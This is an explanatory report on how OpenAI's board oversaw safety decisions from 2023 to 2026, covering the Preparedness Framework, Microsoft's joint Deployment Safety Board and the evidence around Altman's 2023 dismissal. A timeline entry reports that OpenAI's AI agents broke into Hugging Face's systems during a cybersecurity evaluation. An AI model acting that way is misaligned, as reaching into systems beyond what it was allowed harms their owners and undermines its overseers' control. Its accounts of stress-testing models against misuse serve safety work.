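# Board oversight of safety decisions at OpenAI, from the 2023 Preparedness Framework to the 2025 restructuring

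## How is OpenAI governed, and which safety decisions reach its board?

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit board still controls the business. In December 2023 the company published its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for measuring catastrophic risks from its AI models and deciding which models it may develop further or release. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes those decisions, but the board may reverse them. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back, so there was reason from the start to question whether it could use this power in practice.

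### Boards, managers and duties

A board of directors holds final authority over an organisation, while managers, led by a chief executive, run it day to day, hiring the staff and building the products. Directors meet from time to time to approve the largest decisions, check the managers' work and choose the chief executive. Most directors have other jobs, and they rely on what management tells them and the information they think to ask for.

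David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this division to a jury in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI of abandoning their charitable mission. According to the local news site Piedmont Exedra, he testified that a nonprofit's board oversees the officers and employees but does not manage the organisation. He said that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is among the board's most important responsibilities, and that it is appropriate for a board to fire one who is not advancing the mission. Schizer's criticisms of OpenAI deserve some caution because Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour, but this part of his testimony is standard doctrine.

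Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary company, these duties ultimately benefit the stockholders, who own the company, elect the directors and can sue them. A nonprofit has no owners, and its directors must serve its mission. They can turn down a profitable product because it is dangerous without breaching their duties.

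The drawback of this freedom is that no stockholder monitors the board. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", and under Delaware law the state's attorney general represents them, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains.

### The nonprofit and its company

Research on large AI models costs more than donors were likely to give, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. It was a capped-profit company, which meant investors could earn no more than a fixed multiple of what they put in. According to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, its return was capped at 100 times the initial investment, and it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

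The nonprofit's board controlled this company. When OpenAI announced the company, it wrote that the company's primary fiduciary obligation was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter, the organisation's published statement of principles. Investors later agreed to the same priority in the company's operating agreement. As quoted by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the agreement required the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

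In early November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. A majority, or four of the six directors, could add or remove board members. The board was answerable only to itself, as the November 2023 article *Non-profit motives* put it.

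In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. It also renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed these changes on conditions set out in the restructuring agreements. One condition kept the board's Safety and Security Committee inside the nonprofit.

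### What the Preparedness Framework measures

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Some laws define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written to comply with California and European Union law, follows those legal definitions. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on a compute threshold. Its second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers any system that can act on its own and substantially advances the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it.

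The framework is about very large harms. In the first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a catastrophic risk was one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the severe harm or death of many people. OpenAI rated models in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each had a scale running from Low to Critical. Every model received two scores per area, one without safeguards, in the most dangerous version the testers could produce, and one with safeguards in place. The score with safeguards determined what OpenAI could do next. For cybersecurity the scale looked like this:

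| Level | What the model can do | If the score is still this high with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give meaningful help only with non-programming tasks, such as translation | OpenAI may release it |
| Medium | Make attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time needed | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
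| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal | OpenAI may do neither, except for work that makes it safer |

If a model scored High for risk without safeguards, OpenAI had to harden its security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the safeguards.

The 2025 version dropped the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and kept three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at High now needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate for Critical. Staff now judge whether safeguards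 "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, instead of scoring the safeguarded model a second time. This is probably better science, since OpenAI considered the old method flawed, but it arguably makes an outside director's job harder. A director can compare a score with a limit, but has to examine the evidence to contest a judgement about the remaining risk.

A preparedness decision may concern a model's risk level, the adequacy of its safeguards, or whether to go ahead with development or release. All three came up in 2026 with the model Astra. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra in cybersecurity, and it extended its monitoring to every use of the model with tools (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra* (2026).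 It said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which it now judged sufficient. It released the model two days later. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the release announcement, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), mentions any review by the board or its committee.

### One model from evaluation to release

Suppose that OpenAI trains a new model which turns out to be good at hacking, and that everyone follows the 2025 framework.

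Testing starts with automated evaluations. Staff run them on a variant that almost never refuses a request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, and treat the result as a lower bound. The scores go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff that reviews risk evidence. The group may conclude that the model has or has not reached High, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as having human experts try to misuse the model.

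The board could learn of the model at this point. The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and lets it require reports, but does not specify when the committee must be told about a particular model. By contrast, the 2023 version required the staff who ran the tests to give the board a monthly report.

If the group settles on High, staff write a Safeguards Report listing the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard that addresses each, the evidence that it works and the risk that remains. The group can recommend release, request more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions. It sends its recommendation to OpenAI Leadership, the framework's term for the chief executive or their designee. Leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and may do so without the group's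 participation.

Here the board could stop the model. The committee may review Leadership's decision, and the board may reverse it or order a different course. But the framework sets no waiting period between decision and launch, so whether a reversal comes in time depends on how early the committee hears of the decision and how quickly directors act. After launch, the board could still have the model taken off OpenAI's servers, but that would not undo an attack someone had already carried out with it. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make it run), nobody could recall the copies.

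If a model is rated Critical, the framework's most severe category, the decision to continue or halt arises earlier, while the model is still in training. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as overseeing "major model releases". If the committee heard of models only as their release approached, it would be too late to oversee that decision.

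### Four powers a board can have

The other powers depend on the power to be informed, because directors cannot object to a release they have not heard of. The 2023 framework entitled the board to receive documentation without asking for it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly requires OpenAI to present material changes to that document to the committee "for oversight", which is less than asking for its consent.

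Neither version of the Preparedness Framework requires the board to approve a model before release. Under such a requirement, a release would be delayed if the directors were busy, divided or short of information. The restructuring agreements brought the committee closer to having a power of advance approval. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can halt a release even where the risk thresholds would permit it. But a release doesn't need the committee's approval, so the committee has to act before launch day to stop one.

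When a board can reverse decisions but does not have to approve them first, management's decision stands unless the board acts. The 2023 Preparedness Framework ends with two hypothetical scenarios, one about persuasion and one about cyberattacks, and in both the board's only role is to not overrule the decision. To reverse a decision, directors must learn of it, understand it well enough to disagree with the company's own experts, and assemble a majority, possibly within days.

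Dismissing the chief executive is the bluntest of the four powers. It indirectly affects every preparedness decision, because OpenAI Leadership makes those decisions and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, but it doesn't settle any question about a particular model. It also does the most harm to a company when used. A board that has tried it and failed may find its other powers harder to use, because a chief executive who expects to survive a confrontation has less reason to avoid one.

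### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 17 November 2023: The board dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, and McCauley and Toner left the board.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI published the first version of the Preparedness Framework.
- 28 May 2024: OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee. Its members were Altman, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the board's chairman, Bret Taylor, as Fortune (2024) reported.
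- September 2024: Altman left the committee.
- 9 October 2024: Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI published the second version of the framework.
- 28 October 2025: OpenAI completed the restructuring, a day after the date of its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).
- May 2026: The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard testimony about the board's oversight of Altman.
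- July 2026: OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. The *Financial Times* later reported that the company had also disbanded its Preparedness team that month, which OpenAI disputes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
- 7 August 2026: OpenAI disclosed the possible Critical rating for Astra, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
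- 18 August 2026: OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.
- 3 September 2026: OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, two days after confirming the rating.
- 9 September 2026: Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) put him on the PBC's board as well, but the OpenAI Foundation announced him there only as an observer without a vote.
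- 28 September 2026: OpenAI argued that companies should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and said that it was writing a framework for this.
- 18 November 2026: OpenAI published an account of its safeguards from training to release, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.
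- December 2026: The nonprofit's board has eleven members, listed in OpenAI's *Our structure*. Of the six directors of early November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo are among them.

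## What part did Microsoft play in release approval and on OpenAI's board?

Before OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, it already reviewed its most capable models ahead of release with Microsoft, its largest investor. They did this through a joint body called the Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The directors relied on management to tell them what the joint body had approved, and former directors and employees have said that on three occasions in 2022 and 2023 somebody skipped the review or misreported it. After the crisis of November 2023, Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024.

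### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

The Lokmat Times reported that Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's models in Bing, Azure, Office, Windows and other products. Microsoft could therefore release to the public a model that OpenAI had built. In an account of its safety policies for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Microsoft wrote that the two companies had set up the joint body's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough safety review before releases, and that they did so well before any regulator required one.

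Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one triggered a review before its first release or before its "downstream deployment", which would include use in a Microsoft product. Staff then documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. By late 2023 several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. After this process, Microsoft did its own review of the model inside a finished product, where engineers could add further safeguards and measure their effect.

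Microsoft did not name the joint body's members in this account. It also did not publish the thresholds or a voting rule, or say what would happen if one company wanted to release a model and the other objected. Former directors and staff refer to the body's "approval", which implies that a release was supposed to wait for it. If so, the approval requirement was, on paper, a stronger check than the directors' later power to reverse release decisions.

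Unlike OpenAI's directors, the Deployment Safety Board had no say over who ran the company. Microsoft, one of the two companies behind the board, was also a customer waiting to use the models. It had some reason for caution, since a bad launch would hurt it too, but it had no obligation to put OpenAI's mission ahead of its own stockholders.

It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. Microsoft wrote about it in the present tense in 2023 and expected the process to evolve. The review process in the 2025 Preparedness Framework has no step for Microsoft, which suggests that OpenAI's own decisions no longer depend on the joint review. However, the two companies could continue it under their contracts without mentioning it in OpenAI's framework.

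### The test in India

In November 2022 Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot called Sidney in India. Few people elsewhere noticed until February 2023, when Microsoft launched Bing Chat and the chatbot's erratic behaviour in long conversations became news. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that similar problems had appeared in the November test.

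The chatbot used a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and it later emerged that the Deployment Safety Board had not approved the test. Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, described the episode in a 2025 book excerpt. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of that excerpt, Altman failed to tell OpenAI's board that Microsoft had gone ahead without approval. In Hagey's telling, an independent director found out from an employee in a hallway while leaving a long board meeting where nobody had brought it up.

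Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, testified about the test at the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said that the model itself did not present a huge risk. She objected because, she said, OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that staff could count on people following the safety process.

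Zvi Mowshowitz disputed that the direct harm was small. In *OpenAI #12*, he argued that the chatbot's strange conversations went into the training data of later models and plausibly affected all of them permanently. That is speculative, and Campbell's point holds without it, because a company finds out whether its review is binding when someone wants to skip it for a model that seems harmless.

It is harder to tell how much Altman was to blame. Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, but the accounts by Hagey and Campbell show only that Microsoft ran it without approval, not that Altman knew beforehand. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, citing a June 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, also says that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. The better-supported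 complaint against Altman is that he did not tell the directors about the breach.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024, a Microsoft spokesman said the test had not used OpenAI's models. Microsoft later withdrew the denial and confirmed that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 without the joint body's approval.

### The GPT-4 features

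According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that same winter that the joint body had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

For a director, this is arguably worse than the Indian test, because someone told that the safety reviewers approved a release has little reason to ask about it, while someone who has heard nothing may still ask. Toner caught the discrepancy because she checked, but few boards could verify every such statement from a chief executive.

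The evidence for this episode is weaker than for the other two. It rests on a journalist's account of Toner's recollection, and neither the meeting's minutes nor the joint body's decisions are public. Altman may have misunderstood the status of the other two features, but the directors would still have had wrong information about one of the company's few formal safety processes.

OpenAI has answered the former directors' complaints in general terms, by pointing to the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", but TechCrunch lists the Indian test among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Both accounts can be true, because WilmerHale also found a "loss of trust" between the directors and management,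 and a chief executive can lose a board's trust by misreporting a safety review even if the product turns out to be safe.

### GPT-4 Turbo

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster successor to GPT-4, in November 2023. It raised a question that comes up in any threshold-based review: whether an updated version of an approved model needs approval again. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise very critical of Altman over this episode, thought leaving GPT-4 Turbo out of the review would not have been crazy.

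Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's legal department saw no need for the model to go through the joint Deployment Safety Board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). She had checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the Deployment Safety Board reviewed the model.

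Steven Molo, who led the questioning for Musk, went further. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. He asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofits, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to Piedmont Exedra. His answer is not evidence that Altman did these things, and the claim that there was no review conflicts with the testimony of Murati, who had been directly involved and said that the review took place.

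In autumn 2023, the independent directors received the allegation in a 52-page memo from Ilya Sutskever, one of the co-founders on the board. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from 1 October 2025, shows that he had established little of this himself. He agreed that every screenshot in the section came from Murati, and he had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, and he realised in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed a review. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

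This weakens the memo more than the allegation, because Murati has now given her account under oath. Her testimony deserves fairly high weight. She runs a rival company, which might give her a motive to hurt OpenAI, but she also called her criticism "completely management related", and Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Altman could have innocently misread a conversation with Kwon. Still, it seems likely that he misstated the lawyers' view, and unlikely that OpenAI released the model without review.

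The directors could not easily check the story with other managers because they had received their evidence in secret. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he feared that Altman would make the discussions "disappear". Questioning Kwon, who worked for Altman, would have carried the same risk.

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers mostly contested the significance of such testimony. They got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. When *The Verge* asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that on the stand Altman defended OpenAI's turn to a for-profit structure as the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. That defense addresses Musk's wider case but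 is irrelevant to what Altman told Murati.

### A seat without a vote

*Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, states that Microsoft "has no board seat and does not control OpenAI". Six months later the board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft then helped to reverse the decision by offering to hire OpenAI's staff.

On 29 November 2023 Altman announced that the new board would include Microsoft as a non-voting observer. Dee Templeton, a Microsoft vice-president, took the seat. A board observer may attend meetings and read confidential papers but cannot vote, including on the choice of directors, and generally owes the organisation no fiduciary duties. The seat therefore gave Microsoft early notice of whatever reached the board and a chance to comment. Microsoft could have learned of a dispute over a dangerous model, but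 it could not have used the seat to block or force a release. There is no public sign that it used the seat to influence a preparedness decision.

Competition authorities began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI almost at once. In many countries, merger law can apply when a company gains influence over another without buying it outright, and a place in the boardroom may count as evidence of that influence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked for comments on the partnership on 8 December 2023. In January 2024, the European Commission said it was checking whether its merger rules applied, and the US Federal Trade Commission ordered both companies to provide information for a wider inquiry into AI partnerships.

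Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board by letter in July 2024, with immediate effect. It wrote that the new board had made significant progress and that its limited role was no longer necessary. Regulatory pressure was probably a larger reason than Microsoft acknowledged in the letter. OpenAI then dropped observers altogether, including one that Apple had reportedly been due to appoint, and said it would hold regular meetings with partners and investors instead.

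Microsoft still had influence over OpenAI after the withdrawal, since most of that influence had never depended on the seat. In March 2025 the UK authority concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019 but had not gained control of it. It decided that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

### What the contracts gave Microsoft

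Microsoft's influence came from its money, its computing power and its licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI trained its frontier models on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure. In 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion and improved its claim on OpenAI's future revenue. Schizer criticised that deal at the trial because he thought the nonprofit had not properly valued what it gave up. Microsoft's lawyer Randall Jackson responded that the nonprofit's stake in the business was now worth about $200 billion.

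The earlier arrangement was relevant to safety in one respect, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI and OpenAI's board was responsible for deciding when the company had reached it. Altman told the Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". In principle, the directors could have kept the most powerful systems from OpenAI's largest distributor by declaring a model to be AGI. They never did, and the commercial cost would have made this power hard to use.

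The October 2025 restructuring weakened this power. Under the terms the companies announced, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not specify who would decide whether the guardrails were appropriate. Microsoft also received a stake of roughly 27% in the PBC, though the nonprofit still chose the directors.

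Only one of these arrangements, the Deployment Safety Board, gave Microsoft a direct part in deciding whether an OpenAI model was safe to release, and Microsoft bypassed it in India. The observer seat gave Microsoft access to information and let it speak in board discussions for about seven months. The licence and Microsoft's separate product review let it control its own products, for example by keeping a model out of Bing or adding safeguards there. None of the terms announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft a vote on whether OpenAI releases a model through ChatGPT.

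## What did the board know about safety work before it fired Sam Altman?

By November 2023, OpenAI's independent directors knew little about the company's models, though they knew a good deal about Altman. They had reason to think he had misinformed them about the company's safety reviews. There is no public evidence that they received regular written reports on what the models could do or how well the safeguards worked. They relied on what Altman told them, what a few senior employees volunteered and what they happened to hear.

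Most of the evidence comes from people who fell out with Altman. Toner gave her account in a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati later gave depositions in *Musk v. Altman*. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI, but Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the verdict is weak evidence on whether Altman misled his directors. The board's minutes and most of its emails are still private, so much of the evidence relies on people's memories.

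### How information reached the directors

Altman was the directors' main source of information. Toner testified that she "was used to the board not being very informed about things" and had come to believe that he was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field. However, a passage of Toner's deposition, quoted in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, shows that the directors saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in summer 2022, months before its release.

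The closest thing to a formal safety report was the record of the Deployment Safety Board's reviews. Toner discovered that Altman had misdescribed the approval of the GPT-4 features because she asked for the documentation. Directors could therefore get answers by asking, but nobody seems to have sent them such records routinely. Toner said in the podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes worked.

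Accurate information about the reviews would have been of limited use to the board. Toner said in her deposition that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She described the reviewers' methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If she was right, a director could have known that a model had passed review and still had little idea whether it was safe.

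Senior staff sometimes went directly to the board. After GPT-4's release, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), emailed board members that the company was "going off the rails on its mission". He said its priorities were product and revenue first, capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. McCauley emailed her fellow directors that they should be increasing their scrutiny. Leike knew the work at first hand, but his email was a complaint about priorities and gave the directors nothing they could use to assess a particular model.

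Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Brockman, its president, gave the board technical expertise. But the independent directors seem to have had little contact with Sutskever outside meetings. He testified that in 2023, before the autumn, he had dealt with Toner "not too frequently" and with McCauley not frequently either. He saw McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met.

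The directors learned some of what they knew by chance. McCauley heard about the India test in a hallway. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* describes another chance source, its author Nathan Labenz, an outsider who tested GPT-4 before its release by trying to make it misbehave. Labenz took his worries to a director, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong but had never used it. The director was confident of getting access on request. Labenz, who had already had access for more than two months as a prospective customer, was astonished. His account is first-hand, but it covers a conversation with only one unnamed director and doesn't show whether the others had tried the model.

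### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in the podcast (Fortune, 2024). Shivon Zilis, then a director, gave similar testimony. According to Robertson and colleagues, she said that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern, and that this was the first worry about Altman she raised inside the company. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children (Khaleej Times), so she is hardly a neutral witness. "Entire board" must also be imprecise, since Altman and Brockman were on it. But both directors remember first-hand that the board was not told beforehand, and Altman has not denied it.

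Altman's answer is that the launch of ChatGPT did not seem important enough to report to the board. He said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as low-key research, that its underlying model, GPT-3.5, had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a plan for releasing GPT-4. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim check of the podcast, gives this some support, citing a report in *The Atlantic* that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week and that the highest guess was 100,000. The evaluation concludes that Toner's claim is true but would show misconduct only if Altman had broken a rule the board had set, and nobody has produced such a rule.

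That seems fair to Altman, but it also means the directors had no agreed rule on which releases they should hear about and depended on him to guess which ones would be important. He guessed wrong about ChatGPT, the most consequential product the company had launched. The directors do not appear to have thought that ChatGPT itself was dangerous. Toner testified that its safety was not their primary worry, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, a summary of Business Insider's report.

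### The Startup Fund and the independence of directors

At a dinner, other founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board to find out. Toner testified that in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They objected that he had not disclosed this while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

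Nobody disputes that Altman owned the fund. OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in his name because this was the quickest way to start, that it had always meant this to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. By April he no longer owned it. Toner has said he had a financial stake, and without the fund's papers it is hard to say who is right. Her complaint about disclosure is stronger. It rests on her own memory of an email exchange, and OpenAI's explanation of why Altman owned the fund doesn't cover why the directors had to find out from D'Angelo's dinner companions.

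Altman's statements about his wider interests are less clear. The evaluation of Toner's interview found no public statement in which he denied having any financial interest in OpenAI, though he had told the Senate that he had no equity in it. At the trial he confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

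This bears on whether the board could supervise Altman, but not on whether any model was safe. Toner described two other episodes in her deposition that bear on the same question. In one, she recalled, Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

The other episode concerned D'Angelo, who Toner thought had become a more engaged director after seeing GPT-4. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo should leave because of a conflict of interest. Quora had a product, Poe, that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. But the directors had already agreed that a conflict was disqualifying only if a director was closely involved with a company training rival frontier models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then said instead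 that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, and says she later learned that Altman had never tried to resolve the problem. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove an active director.

This last step is an inference about motive, and her account of what passed between Altman and D'Angelo is hearsay. A director whose company buys from OpenAI and its rivals has a conflict of interest worth discussing. Still, changing reasons are a bad sign, and the emails should show whether she remembered them correctly.

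### Toner's paper and the vacant seats

Several directors left in quick succession before the crisis, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements. They considered four people known for their AI safety work: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Any of the four could have helped the independent directors question OpenAI's technical staff. Toner testified that Altman dragged his feet and generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds instead, and she agreed that he had contributed significantly to the deadlock. Preferring candidates with business experience is not in itself evidence of bad faith. Christiano joined the nonprofit's board almost three years later.

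In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Altman told her that she had harmed the company. Sutskever, who voted weeks later to dismiss Altman, testified that publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He also testified that at one point he had expressed support for removing Toner or asking her to leave.

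The former directors complained about what Altman did next. According to the evaluation of Toner's interview, the *New York Times* reported that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley called "absolutely false". The *Wall Street Journal* reported, more mildly, that he had left one director with a misleading impression. Altman said in May 2024 that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events.

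The 2024 evaluation was equivocal about this claim, partly because Toner was the only named source. The evidence is now stronger, because McCauley agreed in her deposition that Altman had misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. She knows firsthand what she said, but has only hearsay for what Altman told someone else. At least one director probably came away with a false belief about her position, but it is harder to tell whether Altman intended that.

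The false belief could have led to Toner's removal. If Brockman sided with Altman and Sutskever was still willing to remove her, the three needed one more vote for a majority, and McCauley's would have been enough. The paper cannot have started the effort to dismiss Altman, because Toner says the directors were already seriously discussing his dismissal when the dispute broke out.

### Sutskever's memo and Murati's evidence

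According to Toner's testimony in Fortune (2026), the events leading to the firing began when Sutskever approached her with concerns about Altman. He had kept them to himself, or at least from the independent directors, for some time. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that he had gathered evidence for about a year, but his deposition supports a weaker claim. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it, because it was not feasible until a majority of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". He compiled screenshots only after D'Angelo, or all three independent directors, asked for them.

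Sutskever sent the resulting 52-page memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever had some first-hand knowledge. He testified that Altman had told him and his colleague Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Much of the rest came from Murati, including the GPT-4 Turbo allegation. She had heard an allegation about Altman's departure from Y Combinator from another executive, Brad Lightcap, so that part was third-hand. Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several named employees, but he did not know whether they ever did.

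Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, two journalists who read the memos, described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness*, 2026). Such evidence is hard for a board to handle because each item has a possible innocent explanation, and the case depends on how many items are accurate. In Sutskever's favour, he had little to gain financially. Heath inferred from a text message by Lightcap that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, whose departure might wreck the company.

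Murati's testimony is better evidence than the memo because she was describing her own dealings with Altman. She said her concern was about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said that he undermined her in her job and put off controversial decisions. Isaac (2024), a *New York Times* reporter, wrote that she had approached the board in the weeks before the dismissal, but Murati has since said that the board sought feedback and she gave it. She did not think that what she had told the directors justified firing him. She pressed them for a fuller justification and testified that their process could not be trusted.

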